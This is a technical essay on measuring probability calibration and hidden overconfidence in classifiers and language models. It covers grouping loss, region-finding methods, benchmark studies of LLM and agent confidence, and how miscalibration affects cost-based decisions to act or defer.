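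*Distance from calibration* is the average amount by which the scores would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated model. It avoids the large jumps that tiny score changes can cause in the exact ECE. Suppose an event is certain in half the cases and impossible in the rest. A model that scores every case at 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If the scores change to 0.501 for the certain cases and 0.499 for the impossible ones, the exact ECE jumps to 0.499, although the model has become slightly better. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001.

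That stability is a drawback for anyone worried about individual cases. The model with scores of 0.91 and 0.99 is close to calibration because changing every score to 0.95 would make it calibrated. But after that change, the model would still be overconfident by 5 points on half of its answers.

The *Calibrated Size Ratio* (CSR), which Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose in *Beyond ECE*, concentrates on confident errors. It is

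CSR = (1/N) × the sum of 1/(1 − s) over all wrong answers,

where N is the total number of answers. An error at a score of 0.9 counts 10, and an error at 0.99 counts 100. For a calibrated model the expected value is 1. A CSR of 5 means that one would expect to see these errors in a calibrated dataset five times as large.

The CSR does well on two of the examples. It is 5 for the model with scores of 0.91 and 0.99. It is only 1.145 for the 50 rare cases, but that is six standard deviations above 1 by the paper's formula. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also prove that a model with at least one wrong answer can have an ECE below 1/N and an arbitrarily large CSR.

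They tested the measure on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Before recalibration, the CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. With isotonic regression, the number of such datasets rose to ten, while with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, it fell to zero. Isotonic regression can assign a score of exactly 1 to a top group that happened to contain no errors in the calibration data. By the rule of three, an error-free group of 100 cases supports a score of only about 0.97.

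I would not use the CSR alone. Overconfidence at one score can cancel underconfidence at another. For example, if half the answers have a score of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.6 and are always right, the CSR is exactly 1. A single wrong answer with a score very close to 1 can also dominate the total. The paper converts the CSR into a "risk probability", which is one minus the p-value of a test for overconfidence, so a value of 95% does not mean that the model is overconfident with 95% probability.

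### A flat histogram from wrong forecasts

Meteorologists faced a similar problem with forecasts of quantities such as temperature. An *ensemble forecast* consists of many runs of a weather model, for example from slightly different starting conditions. After each forecast, an evaluator records where the observed temperature ranks among the runs. If the ensemble is reliable, each rank should occur equally often, so a chart of these frequencies, called a *rank histogram*, should be flat. Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that unreliable ensembles can also produce a flat histogram.

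*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an exact version of Hamill's example. A master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high by half a standard deviation, and another's are too low by the same amount. The third student gets the centre right but makes the variance 69% too large.

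The observed values fall too often in the low ranks for the first student, in the high ranks for the second, and in the middle for the third. These errors almost cancel when the three students' forecasts are pooled. The share of observations below any forecast percentile then differs from the correct share by at most 0.32 percentage points, and the histogram of 10,000 simulated forecasts looks flat. A separate histogram for each student would reveal the problem. The observed value falls below the first student's median forecast 69% of the time and below the second's 31% of the time, when both figures should be 50%.

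To see this, the evaluator has to know which student made each forecast. Höltgen and Williamson suggest that the custom of grouping cases by score comes partly from early weather forecasting, where evaluators had the forecasts and outcomes but not the information behind them. The forecasters also used only a few values, such as multiples of 10%, so the groups seemed natural. Evaluators of machine-learning models usually have the inputs, so they can also group cases by age, hospital or type of image, or use a method that searches for miscalibrated regions.

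### What a calibration report should state

A report should give at least the counts and an interval for each bin. Here are the 1,000 invented patients from the first section, with intervals added.

| Scores in bin | Patients | Average score | Frequency | 95% interval for the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11–0.17 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.39 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 |
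| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52–0.71 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.82 |

The 8-point gap in the fourth bin could be due to chance, since the interval includes 0.70. The 4-point gap in the first bin is better established because that bin has five times as many patients. In the top bin, even the upper end of the interval is well below the average score.

The report should also say how the evaluator chose the bins and how much the ECE changes with other choices, preferably after correcting for bias. For the highest scores, raw counts such as "three errors in 1,400 answers with scores above 0.99" are more useful than a summary because readers can work out what conclusions the data support.

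Finally, a calibration report should list every grouping the evaluator tried, including those that showed no problem. If someone tests 20 groups at the 5% level, on average one will look miscalibrated even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Group size also matters, because 40 cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate of 7%.

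## How much hidden overconfidence do real models have?

Measuring grouping loss directly requires q(x) for every input. But a given patient or photograph usually appears in the data only once, and one outcome gives very little information about a probability. Evaluators can instead count outcomes over a *region*, meaning a set of similar inputs. If two regions have the same score but clearly different outcome frequencies, the score is wrong in at least one of them. Such regions are hard to find because nobody knows in advance what the overconfident cases have in common.

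### A lower bound on grouping loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide cases with the same score into regions and apply the law of total variance. Counting outcomes shows how much the average of q varies between regions, but not how much q varies within them. The variance within regions cannot be negative, so the variance between them is a lower bound on the grouping loss.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose an evaluator splits the cases into two regions of 500, and 180 of the 200 hard cases end up in the same region. The model will be right on about 82.8% of the cases in that region and 97.2% in the other. The variance between these two accuracies is 0.0052, about a sixth of the true grouping loss of 0.0324. A split that put all the hard cases in one region and all the others in the second would recover the full loss.

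The procedure for a neural network has five steps.

1. Divide the test cases into two halves with the same distribution of scores, and sort each half into 15 bins by score.
2. In each bin, fit a decision tree to the first half. The tree splits the cases by thresholds on the numbers in the network's last internal layer, choosing splits that best predict which answers are correct. Its final groups are the regions.
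3. In the second half, count how often the answers in each region are correct, and compute the variance of these frequencies within each bin, weighting regions by size.
4. Subtract the part of that variance that comes from sampling noise.
5. Subtract the part that comes from binning, and average over the bins.

The second half is necessary because a tree will always find some splits that look good by luck on the data used to fit it. Even on fresh data, small regions differ by chance. If q were 0.9 for all 1,000 cases and the tree made 40 regions of 25, the variance in step 3 would average 0.0035, although the true grouping loss is zero. For a bin with n cases and outcome frequency c, and regions with nⱼ cases and frequencies mⱼ, the corrected estimate is

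Σ (nⱼ/n)(mⱼ − c)² − Σ (nⱼ/n) mⱼ(1 − mⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) + c(1 − c)/(n − 1).

Step 5 is necessary because binning raises the grouping loss, and a tree might pick up this increase by separating, say, cases scored 0.81 from cases scored 0.86. To correct for this, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth curve of outcome frequency against score and subtract the curve's variance within each bin. This correction is only about 0.0004 for a calibrated model with evenly spread scores and 15 bins, but it can be much larger for a miscalibrated one. In simulations where they knew the true grouping loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value but below it when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too high.

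They also draw a *grouping diagram*, a reliability diagram with each bin split into two regions. Each bin has its usual point for the average, plus two more showing the outcome frequency in each region. A model's bin averages can all lie on the diagonal while its region points lie far above and below it.

### Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this method to 15 image classifiers and to larger versions of most of them. All were trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on two datasets with *distribution shift*, meaning that the images differ in kind from the training data. ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 of the categories, including paintings, toys, tattoos and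 origami.

Here are the results for two modern networks and for AlexNet, a much older one. The grouping-loss column gives the lower bound after isotonic regression.

| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Calibration loss before | Calibration loss after | Grouping loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | Ordinary | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large | With added snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
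| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16 | Ordinary | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ViT L-16 | With added snow | 40.9% | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ViT L-16 | ImageNet-R | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.5% | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

(The noise correction can make an estimate slightly negative.)

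The table uses the two-class form of the Brier score, in which the 1,000-case example has a grouping loss of 0.065. ConvNeXt Large comes close to that on ImageNet-R. Its recalibrated scores are typically wrong by at least 17 percentage points, even though its calibration loss is zero to three decimal places. On snowy photographs, the model was almost perfectly calibrated even before recalibration, so a reliability diagram would not have revealed a problem.

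The recalibration data came from the same shifted images as the test data, so a hospital that recalibrates a model on its own patients could face the same problem.

Some of those groups are easy to recognize. At the same confidence score, the networks were right more often on sketches than on tattoos or embroidery. Mixing image types can hide such differences. Most networks showed more grouping loss when every photograph had added snow than when each had one of 19 corruptions, chosen at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suspect that errors from different corruptions cancelled out.

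They found the same contrast in text. A classifier trained on five of the ten Yahoo Answers topics judged whether a question was about a given topic. On those five, its accuracy was 88% and the estimated grouping loss was 0.000. On the other five, its accuracy was 71% and the estimated grouping loss was at least 0.015 before and after recalibration.

Training probably explains part of the contrast. The last layer of such a network computes weighted sums of the same internal numbers that the decision tree uses, and training adjusts the weights until the errors no longer correlate with those numbers. This removes simple patterns of overconfidence on familiar data, but it doesn't protect against them on new kinds of input.

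The near-zero results on ordinary photographs understate the grouping loss. A photograph usually contains enough information to determine the correct label, so, as with factual questions, nearly all of a recalibrated classifier's loss must be grouping loss. The tree could not detect it from the network's internal numbers. A low estimate therefore rules out a simple pattern of errors that someone could exploit, but it does not show how many confident errors there are.

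### Questions about obscure people

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked early open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families about people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They took about 10,000 facts of each kind from a knowledge base.

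They obtained confidence scores either by asking the model for a probability along with its answer or by asking the same question several times and measuring how well the answers agreed. Agreement gave much better scores, but the models were generally overconfident with both methods.

The agreement scores for Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates gave a reliability diagram close to the diagonal. When Chen and colleagues grouped the people by how many Wikipedia pages link to them, they found that the scores were less well calibrated for obscure people. Calibration varied more by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people, and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

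Yet the estimated grouping loss for this model on this kind of question was close to zero. Grouping loss weights each group by its size, so a small group with very large errors adds little to it, just as rare cases add little to the expected calibration error (ECE). The decision tree may also have missed the groups defined by nationality.

Isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss in every reported case, but often left the grouping loss in place or raised it. The clearest example is LLaMA-7B on songs. Here are its results with agreement scores, converted to the one-event form.

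| Scores | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.293 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.170 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| After isotonic regression in each of eight regions | 0.135 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

After ordinary recalibration, the scores were still typically wrong by at least 21 points. Some of the rise in grouping loss may be real, since recalibration can merge scores that had different outcome frequencies, but some may only reflect the tree detecting more of the loss the second time. Recalibrating each region separately helped here but showed no advantage on questions with long, open-ended answers.

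### Learning where the errors are

Decision trees split the input space with simple thresholds, which may not separate overconfident cases from the rest. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead train a small network to group cases. Their target is the *miscalibration field*, the difference q(x) − s(x) at each input, which is negative where the model is overconfident.

They begin with each case's *residual*, the outcome minus the score. A correct answer with a score of 0.9 has a residual of 0.1, and a wrong one has a residual of −0.9. One residual is mostly noise, but the average over many similar cases approaches their average q − s.

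The small network takes the language model's internal representation of a question and maps it to a point in a new space. The estimate for a new case is a weighted average of the residuals of the training cases,

estimate = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/σ²),

where dᵢ is the distance to training case i in the new space and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train the network to make the average squared estimate as large as possible, which rewards it for separating easy cases from hard ones. In the 1,000-case example, a network that mixes them gives estimates of about 0 because their residuals cancel. Separating them gives estimates of 0.09 and −0.36 and raises the average square to 0.8 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0324, which equals the grouping loss. For a miscalibrated model, the largest possible average square without noise is the calibration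 loss plus the grouping loss.

With real data, the network could place every case far from all the others. Each estimate would then be the case's own residual, and the average squared estimate would be 0.09, the whole Brier score, which would count chance as error. To prevent this, the training adds a penalty whenever the total weight around a case falls below 20. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose the remaining settings by checking whether adding the estimates to the scores improves the Brier score on separate data.

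They first tested the method on 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. Although the method had no information about the clusters, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. It did worse when the errors were small and changed direction rapidly across the input space.

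### Twelve language models and four benchmarks

The main study covers four benchmarks and 12 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and MedMCQA, which has medical exam questions. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the task is to identify which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

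For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labeled test cases overconfident if their estimates were below −0.05 and underconfident if they were above 0.05. They then measured the smooth ECE in each region, using test outcomes that had not been used to find the regions. The "gap" is the error in the worse region minus the error over the whole test set. It was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs.

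| Benchmark | Models with a gap of at least 0.06 | Largest gap | Share of test cases in that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.132 (Qwen3-8B) | 36% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 (Llama-3.2-3B) | 41% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 (Gemma-3-1B) | 0.7% |

According to the main text, the worst region held an average of 41% of the test cases across these 18 pairs. But the sizes listed in the appendix average about 26%, and a separate summary there gives a median of 50%. By any of these figures, the regions are usually too large to dismiss as a few odd cases. The last row of the table is an exception, since its region holds 0.7% of the MMLU-Pro test set, or about eight questions.

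The other 30 pairs had smaller gaps, several of them indistinguishable from zero. A model that is equally overconfident everywhere also has no gap, so a gap near zero does not show that a model is well calibrated.

Searching for the worst region can find a gap even in random data. To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training data of six pairs and repeated the search 20 times for each. In three pairs, the average gap fell to zero. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, it was still 0.063, compared with 0.135 for the real data in this check. So the pattern for that pair is real, but a gap just above 0.06 is weak evidence by itself. They did not run this check on most of the 18 pairs.

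The gap also includes some ordinary miscalibration, because the models had not been recalibrated first. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration over the whole test set, but they were inconsistent in the overconfident and underconfident regions and often made the scores worse on cases that had been well calibrated. Corrections based on the estimated field reduced the error in both regions and helped most where the field varied most.

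For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the overconfident and underconfident regions each contained a mixture of subjects, so an evaluator who checked calibration separately for law, physics and history could have missed much of the pattern. Another paper, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), uses a model's written reasoning to help define groups.

In several model families, the field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that abilities may improve unevenly as models grow, so that confidence comes to match accuracy in some areas but not others. The gaps followed a less regular pattern. On HH-RLHF, they rose from 0.083 to 0.101 to 0.132 across three sizes of Qwen3, but across three sizes of Llama they rose from 0.011 to 0.106 and then fell to 0.002. The study included no model above 14 billion parameters, so it is a poor basis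 for predicting what happens in the largest models.

All 12 are also *base models*, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their scores spread over a wider range and earlier work suggests that further training often harms calibration. The method needs outcomes that are either right or wrong, so it does not yet cover open-ended answers.

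The method also does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any single input. Each estimate is an average over neighbours, and there is no proof that the learned space puts the right cases together. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the training with different random starting points, the estimates for the six pairs agreed in 79% to 91% of cases on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

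### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for this *hard–easy effect*, with the main analyses registered in advance. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, but nearly all were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension.

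The way researchers sort questions by difficulty can create apparent overconfidence. If they call a question hard because the models got it wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident on the hard ones. Question sets also differ in ways other than difficulty, which makes them harder to compare.

To avoid both problems, Michael and colleagues built *LifeEval*. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, making this one of the few tests where researchers know q and can compare it directly with the score.

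For a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The margin is stated in the question, so the models had the information they needed to adjust.

The average over all the questions hides much of this for some models.

| Model | Average confidence | Average actual probability | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
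|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The last column is the slope of a straight-line fit of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is how far the best possible guess falls short of certainty. GPT-o3's average confidence is almost exactly right, but its overconfidence rises by about 9 points when a question is 50 points harder. A slope of 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's confidence was roughly 80% whatever the margin, so recalibrating it would make it close to the forecaster who always gives the base rate.

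The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. When confidence tracks difficulty this closely, most of the remaining error depends only on the stated confidence, so recalibration can remove it.

Breakdowns by subject are less clean but support the same conclusion. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct on questions such as "name one country where this language is spoken". Accuracy was almost perfect for languages and rivers and much lower for regions and awards. Pooling all the questions would have let the easy subjects dominate and hidden the poor calibration on the hard ones, so the study calculates each measure separately for each subject and then averages the results.

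Not all models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions of four types. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. With an average of 50 questions per type, a gap of 5 or 10 points for one model on one type could easily be due to chance.

### The same questions in other languages

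*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration across languages in eight model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used professional-quality human translations of the same exam questions, so the subject matter stayed the same. LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% across 14 other languages.

LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, so this is mostly not hidden overconfidence. Aya, a model family built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English, so a single diagram for all languages would have shown the problem. Qwen3 had the smallest gap between English and the other languages, at 12.1% against 13.7%. One family, Olmo3, was slightly worse calibrated in English.

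The figures for single languages are less reliable. For Chinese, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 23%, an ECE of 42% and confidence scores that separate LLaMA3's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. With those results, the Brier score should be about 0.35 or more, but they list it as 0.196.

The scores of all eight families separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English. LLaMA3 fell from 80 to 64 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Recalibrating the model for each language would not fix this.

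### Agents that predict their own success

An AI agent carries out a task, such as fixing a bug, in many steps, and its confidence is usually an estimate of whether the whole task will succeed. The published evidence on agents consists mainly of averages, and some of these show very poor calibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of obtaining confidence from agents. All three produced confidence that was too high but still useful for ranking.

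A 55-point gap is easy to see in any reliability diagram, and recalibration could remove it. Whether the recalibrated number would be safe to use on a particular task depends on how much the error varies between tasks with the same score, which these averages don't show.

Pooling an agent's confidence over all the steps of its tasks can also make it look better at predicting failure than it is. If long runs fail more often than short ones, an agent that simply lowers its confidence with every step will appear to foresee failure, even if it cannot tell a promising run from a hopeless one at the same step. Differences in difficulty between tasks can have the same effect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tries to separate out these effects.

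Researchers can run an agent on the same task repeatedly, which gives them an advantage they lack with patients and photographs. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks each model for its chance of success before a task, averages five such estimates, and compares the result with the success rate over repeated attempts. That success rate estimates q for the task directly, without regions or neighbours, but it is noisy. With ten attempts at a task that succeeds half the time, the typical error is 16 percentage points. The study's measure of overconfidence averages the differences over all tasks, so an overestimate on one task can cancel an underestimate on another. Averaging the squared differences would prevent that cancellation, though researchers would need to subtract the noise from the limited number of attempts.

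## When does hidden overconfidence change a decision?

Hidden overconfidence does harm when someone acts on a case they would have deferred had they known its true conditional probability. This happens when the threshold for acting lies between the true probability and the score. An error of one percentage point can therefore do serious harm, while a score can be 36 points too high without changing any decision. The threshold follows from the consequences of acting and of deferring.

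### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 1, acting on a right answer costs nothing, and deferring a case costs 0.2, perhaps for a doctor's time. If an answer is correct with probability q, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Acting is therefore cheaper than deferring when 1 − q is below 0.2, or in other words when q is above 0.8. If an error costs L and a deferral costs d, the threshold is

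t = 1 − d/L.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The rule doesn't require an exact value of q. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that someone who knows q is above 0.8 can act without knowing whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

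*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the threshold t for any choice between two actions. Compared with the alternative, let A be the loss from acting if the answer is wrong, and let B be the gain from acting if it is right. Then t = A/(A + B). Here A = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and B = 0.2, so t is again 0.8.

The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. By the formula, the bank should approve a $100 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 84.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 96.2%. If the probability is 90% for both, the bank should approve the $100 payment and refuse the $1,000 one.

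### The best rule that uses only the score

Someone who sees only the score has no basis for treating two cases with the same score differently. If answers with that score are right with frequency c, acting on them gives an average loss of 1 − c, and deferring them gives a loss of 0.2. The average loss is therefore lowest when they act if c is at least 0.8 and defer otherwise. Choosing at random for each case cannot lower it further, because the result is a weighted average of the two losses.

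The same argument applies at every score, so the best rule that uses the score alone is to recalibrate it and compare the result with the threshold t. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decisions between two actions. Moving the threshold works equally well if recalibration would not reverse the order of any scores. For example, if t is 0.8 and answers scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time, one can leave the scores unchanged and act only at 0.9 or above. Finding that new threshold requires the same data as recalibrating.

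The proof assumes that the frequencies are known. If a planner has to estimate probabilities from a sample, the threshold derived from costs may perform poorly in the worst case, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025). The paper proposes choosing the prediction method and the thresholds together to minimize the largest possible regret.

Even when the frequencies are known, the best rule that uses only the score can lead to large losses. In the 1,000-case example, every case has a score of 0.9, so the rule acts on all of them. But the 200 hard cases have a q of 0.54, below the threshold of 0.8, so someone who knew this would defer them.

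| | Act on all 1,000 | Defer the 200 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 100 | 8 |
| Deferrals | 0 | 200 |
| Expected cost | 100 | 8 + 40 = 48 |

The *regret* is the difference, 52 in total or 0.052 per case. More than half of the expected loss is avoidable, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the threshold is right.

Knowing the stakes can sometimes make up for an overconfident score. If an error on a hard case carried a loss of 5 instead of 1, and the hospital could recognize such cases in advance, its threshold for acting on them would be 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96, so it would defer them despite their score of 0.9. If it couldn't recognize them and kept acting, the regret would rise to 0.42 per case.

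The calculation also assumes that every deferral has the same expected loss, which may be false if the doctor makes mistakes too. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies small models that can pass cases to larger ones. It proves that a case is worth passing on only if the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for using the second model. Suppose the 0.2 loss from deferring consists of 0.05 for the doctor's time and 0.15 for the doctor's usual errors, but the doctor gets half of the hard cases wrong. Deferring a hard case then has an expected loss of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for acting on the model's answer, so the hospital should act on the answer even though the model is overconfident.

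### Calibration regret and grouping regret

Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the regret into two parts. *Calibration regret* is the loss from treating the raw scores as probabilities instead of using the best decision rule based only on the scores. *Grouping regret* is the remaining loss from using that rule instead of one that uses q.

Calibration regret has an exact formula. For cases with score s and outcome frequency c, it is

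L × |c − t| if s and c fall on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

Miscalibration adds no loss unless it changes the decision. When it does, the added loss grows with the distance between the true frequency and the decision threshold. If the model had scored the 1,000 cases at 0.97, 7 points above the true frequency of 0.9, the hospital would still act on all of them, as it should, and the calibration regret would be zero. If the model had scored them at 0.75, 15 points below the true frequency, the hospital would defer all of them and incur a loss of 0.2 per case instead of 0.1, so the calibration regret would be 0.1 per case.

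Calibration regret is zero at every threshold only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Several recent papers therefore measure miscalibration by its effect on decisions, using the *calibration decision loss* that Hu and Wu introduced in 2024. This is the largest calibration regret that any decision-maker with utilities between 0 and 1 could suffer. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) includes the theorem behind it, that the best way to act on calibrated predictions is to treat them as true. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) study how to measure this loss, or close variants of it, from limited data. But these measures compare the decision-maker only with others who use the same scores, so the calibration decision loss in the 1,000-case example is zero.

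Grouping regret comes only from cases where q and c lie on opposite sides of the threshold, each of which contributes L × |q − t|. In the 1,000-case example, a fifth of the cases contribute 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.26 each, which gives the average of 0.052. This formula is exact but requires q for every case. Evaluators can more easily estimate the grouping loss, which is just the variance of q, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues ask what evaluators can infer about the regret from that variance.

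### Bounds on the grouping regret

Let G be the grouping loss at a given score. If c is at or above t, the grouping regret is at least

L × (G − (1 − c)(c − t)), or 0 if this is negative,

and at most

½ × L × (√(G + (c − t)²) − (c − t)).

If c is below t, the lower bound has c(t − c) instead of (1 − c)(c − t), and the upper bound has t − c instead of c − t.

The lower bound subtracts the largest variance that q could have without changing any decision. In the example, all the decisions would be right if every q were between 0.8 and 1. Since q averages 0.9, its variance could then be at most 0.01, which would happen if half the cases had a q of 0.8 and half had a q of 1. The actual grouping loss is 0.0324, so some cases must have a q below 0.8.

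The formula follows from comparing the regret in each case with the product (t − q)(1 − q), taking L = 1. When q is below t, the regret from acting is t − q, and the product is at most that. When q is above t, the regret is zero, and the product is zero or negative. The product therefore never exceeds the regret. Its average over all cases is exactly G − (1 − c)(c − t), so the average regret is at least that large.

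For the upper bound, the regret from acting on a case is ½[|q − t| − (q − t)]. The average of q − t is c − t. Since |q − t| is the distance from q to the threshold, its average is at most the root-mean-square distance, √(G + (c − t)²).

In the 1,000-case example, the lower bound is 0.0324 − 0.01 = 0.0224 and the upper bound is ½ × (√0.0424 − 0.1) = 0.0530. The true regret of 0.052 is close to the upper bound because the easy and hard cases are at similar distances from the threshold (0.19 and 0.26). The upper bound would be exact if all the distances were equal.

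Using the bounds requires an estimate of G, and estimation methods usually capture only part of it, so the true regret can exceed the calculated upper bound. For example, the split from the last section, with 180 of the 200 hard cases in one region, gives an estimated grouping loss of only 0.0052. The upper bound calculated from that estimate is 0.0116, less than a quarter of the true regret.

### The same grouping loss at different thresholds

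The grouping loss of the 1,000-case example is always 0.0324, but the regret depends heavily on the cost of a deferral. The cost of an error is 1 throughout the table.

| Cost of a deferral | Threshold t | Best score-only rule | Lower bound | Regret per case | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Act on all | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Act on all | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Either | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.090 |
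| 0.05 | 0.95 | Defer all | 0 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | Defer all | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |

When the loss from a deferral is 0.5, even the hard cases are worth acting on, because their 0.54 probability of being correct is above the threshold. The model is still overconfident by 36 points on each of them, but knowing q would not change any decision. At a threshold of 0.995, even the easy cases fall below it, so deferring every case is right. At 0.95, the regret comes instead from deferring 800 easy cases that the hospital could safely have acted on.

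The regret is largest when the threshold t equals c. If L = 1, this maximum lies between G and half the square root of G, so any grouping loss causes some regret. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that grouping loss matters more than miscalibration when c is near t. When c is further from t, miscalibration usually matters more, provided it changes the decision.

This seems reassuring about confident predictions, because a calibrated score of 0.99 is far from a threshold of 0.5. Even if all the errors came from 1% of cases with a q of 0, the average regret would be only 0.005 per case.

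But when an error is far worse than a deferral, the threshold is close to 1, and the most confident predictions are closest to it. Suppose an error is as bad as 1,000 deferrals, so that t = 0.999, and a calibrated model gives 10,000 cases a score of 0.9995. Of the five expected errors, four are in 100 cases with a q of 0.96, and one is in the other 9,900.

The rule acts on every case, with an expected loss equal to 5,000 deferrals. Deferring the 100 risky cases would reduce that to 1,100, with 100 from the deferrals and 1,000 from the one expected error that remains. Hidden overconfidence accounts for 78% of the expected loss, yet the grouping loss is only 0.000016, about 2,000 times smaller than in the 1,000-case example.

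The bounds help little here because they are so wide: they put the regret between 0.016 and 1.75 deferrals per case, and the true value is 0.39. With only about five errors in 10,000 cases, an evaluator would also struggle to discover that four of them belong to the same group.

### Correcting scores region by region

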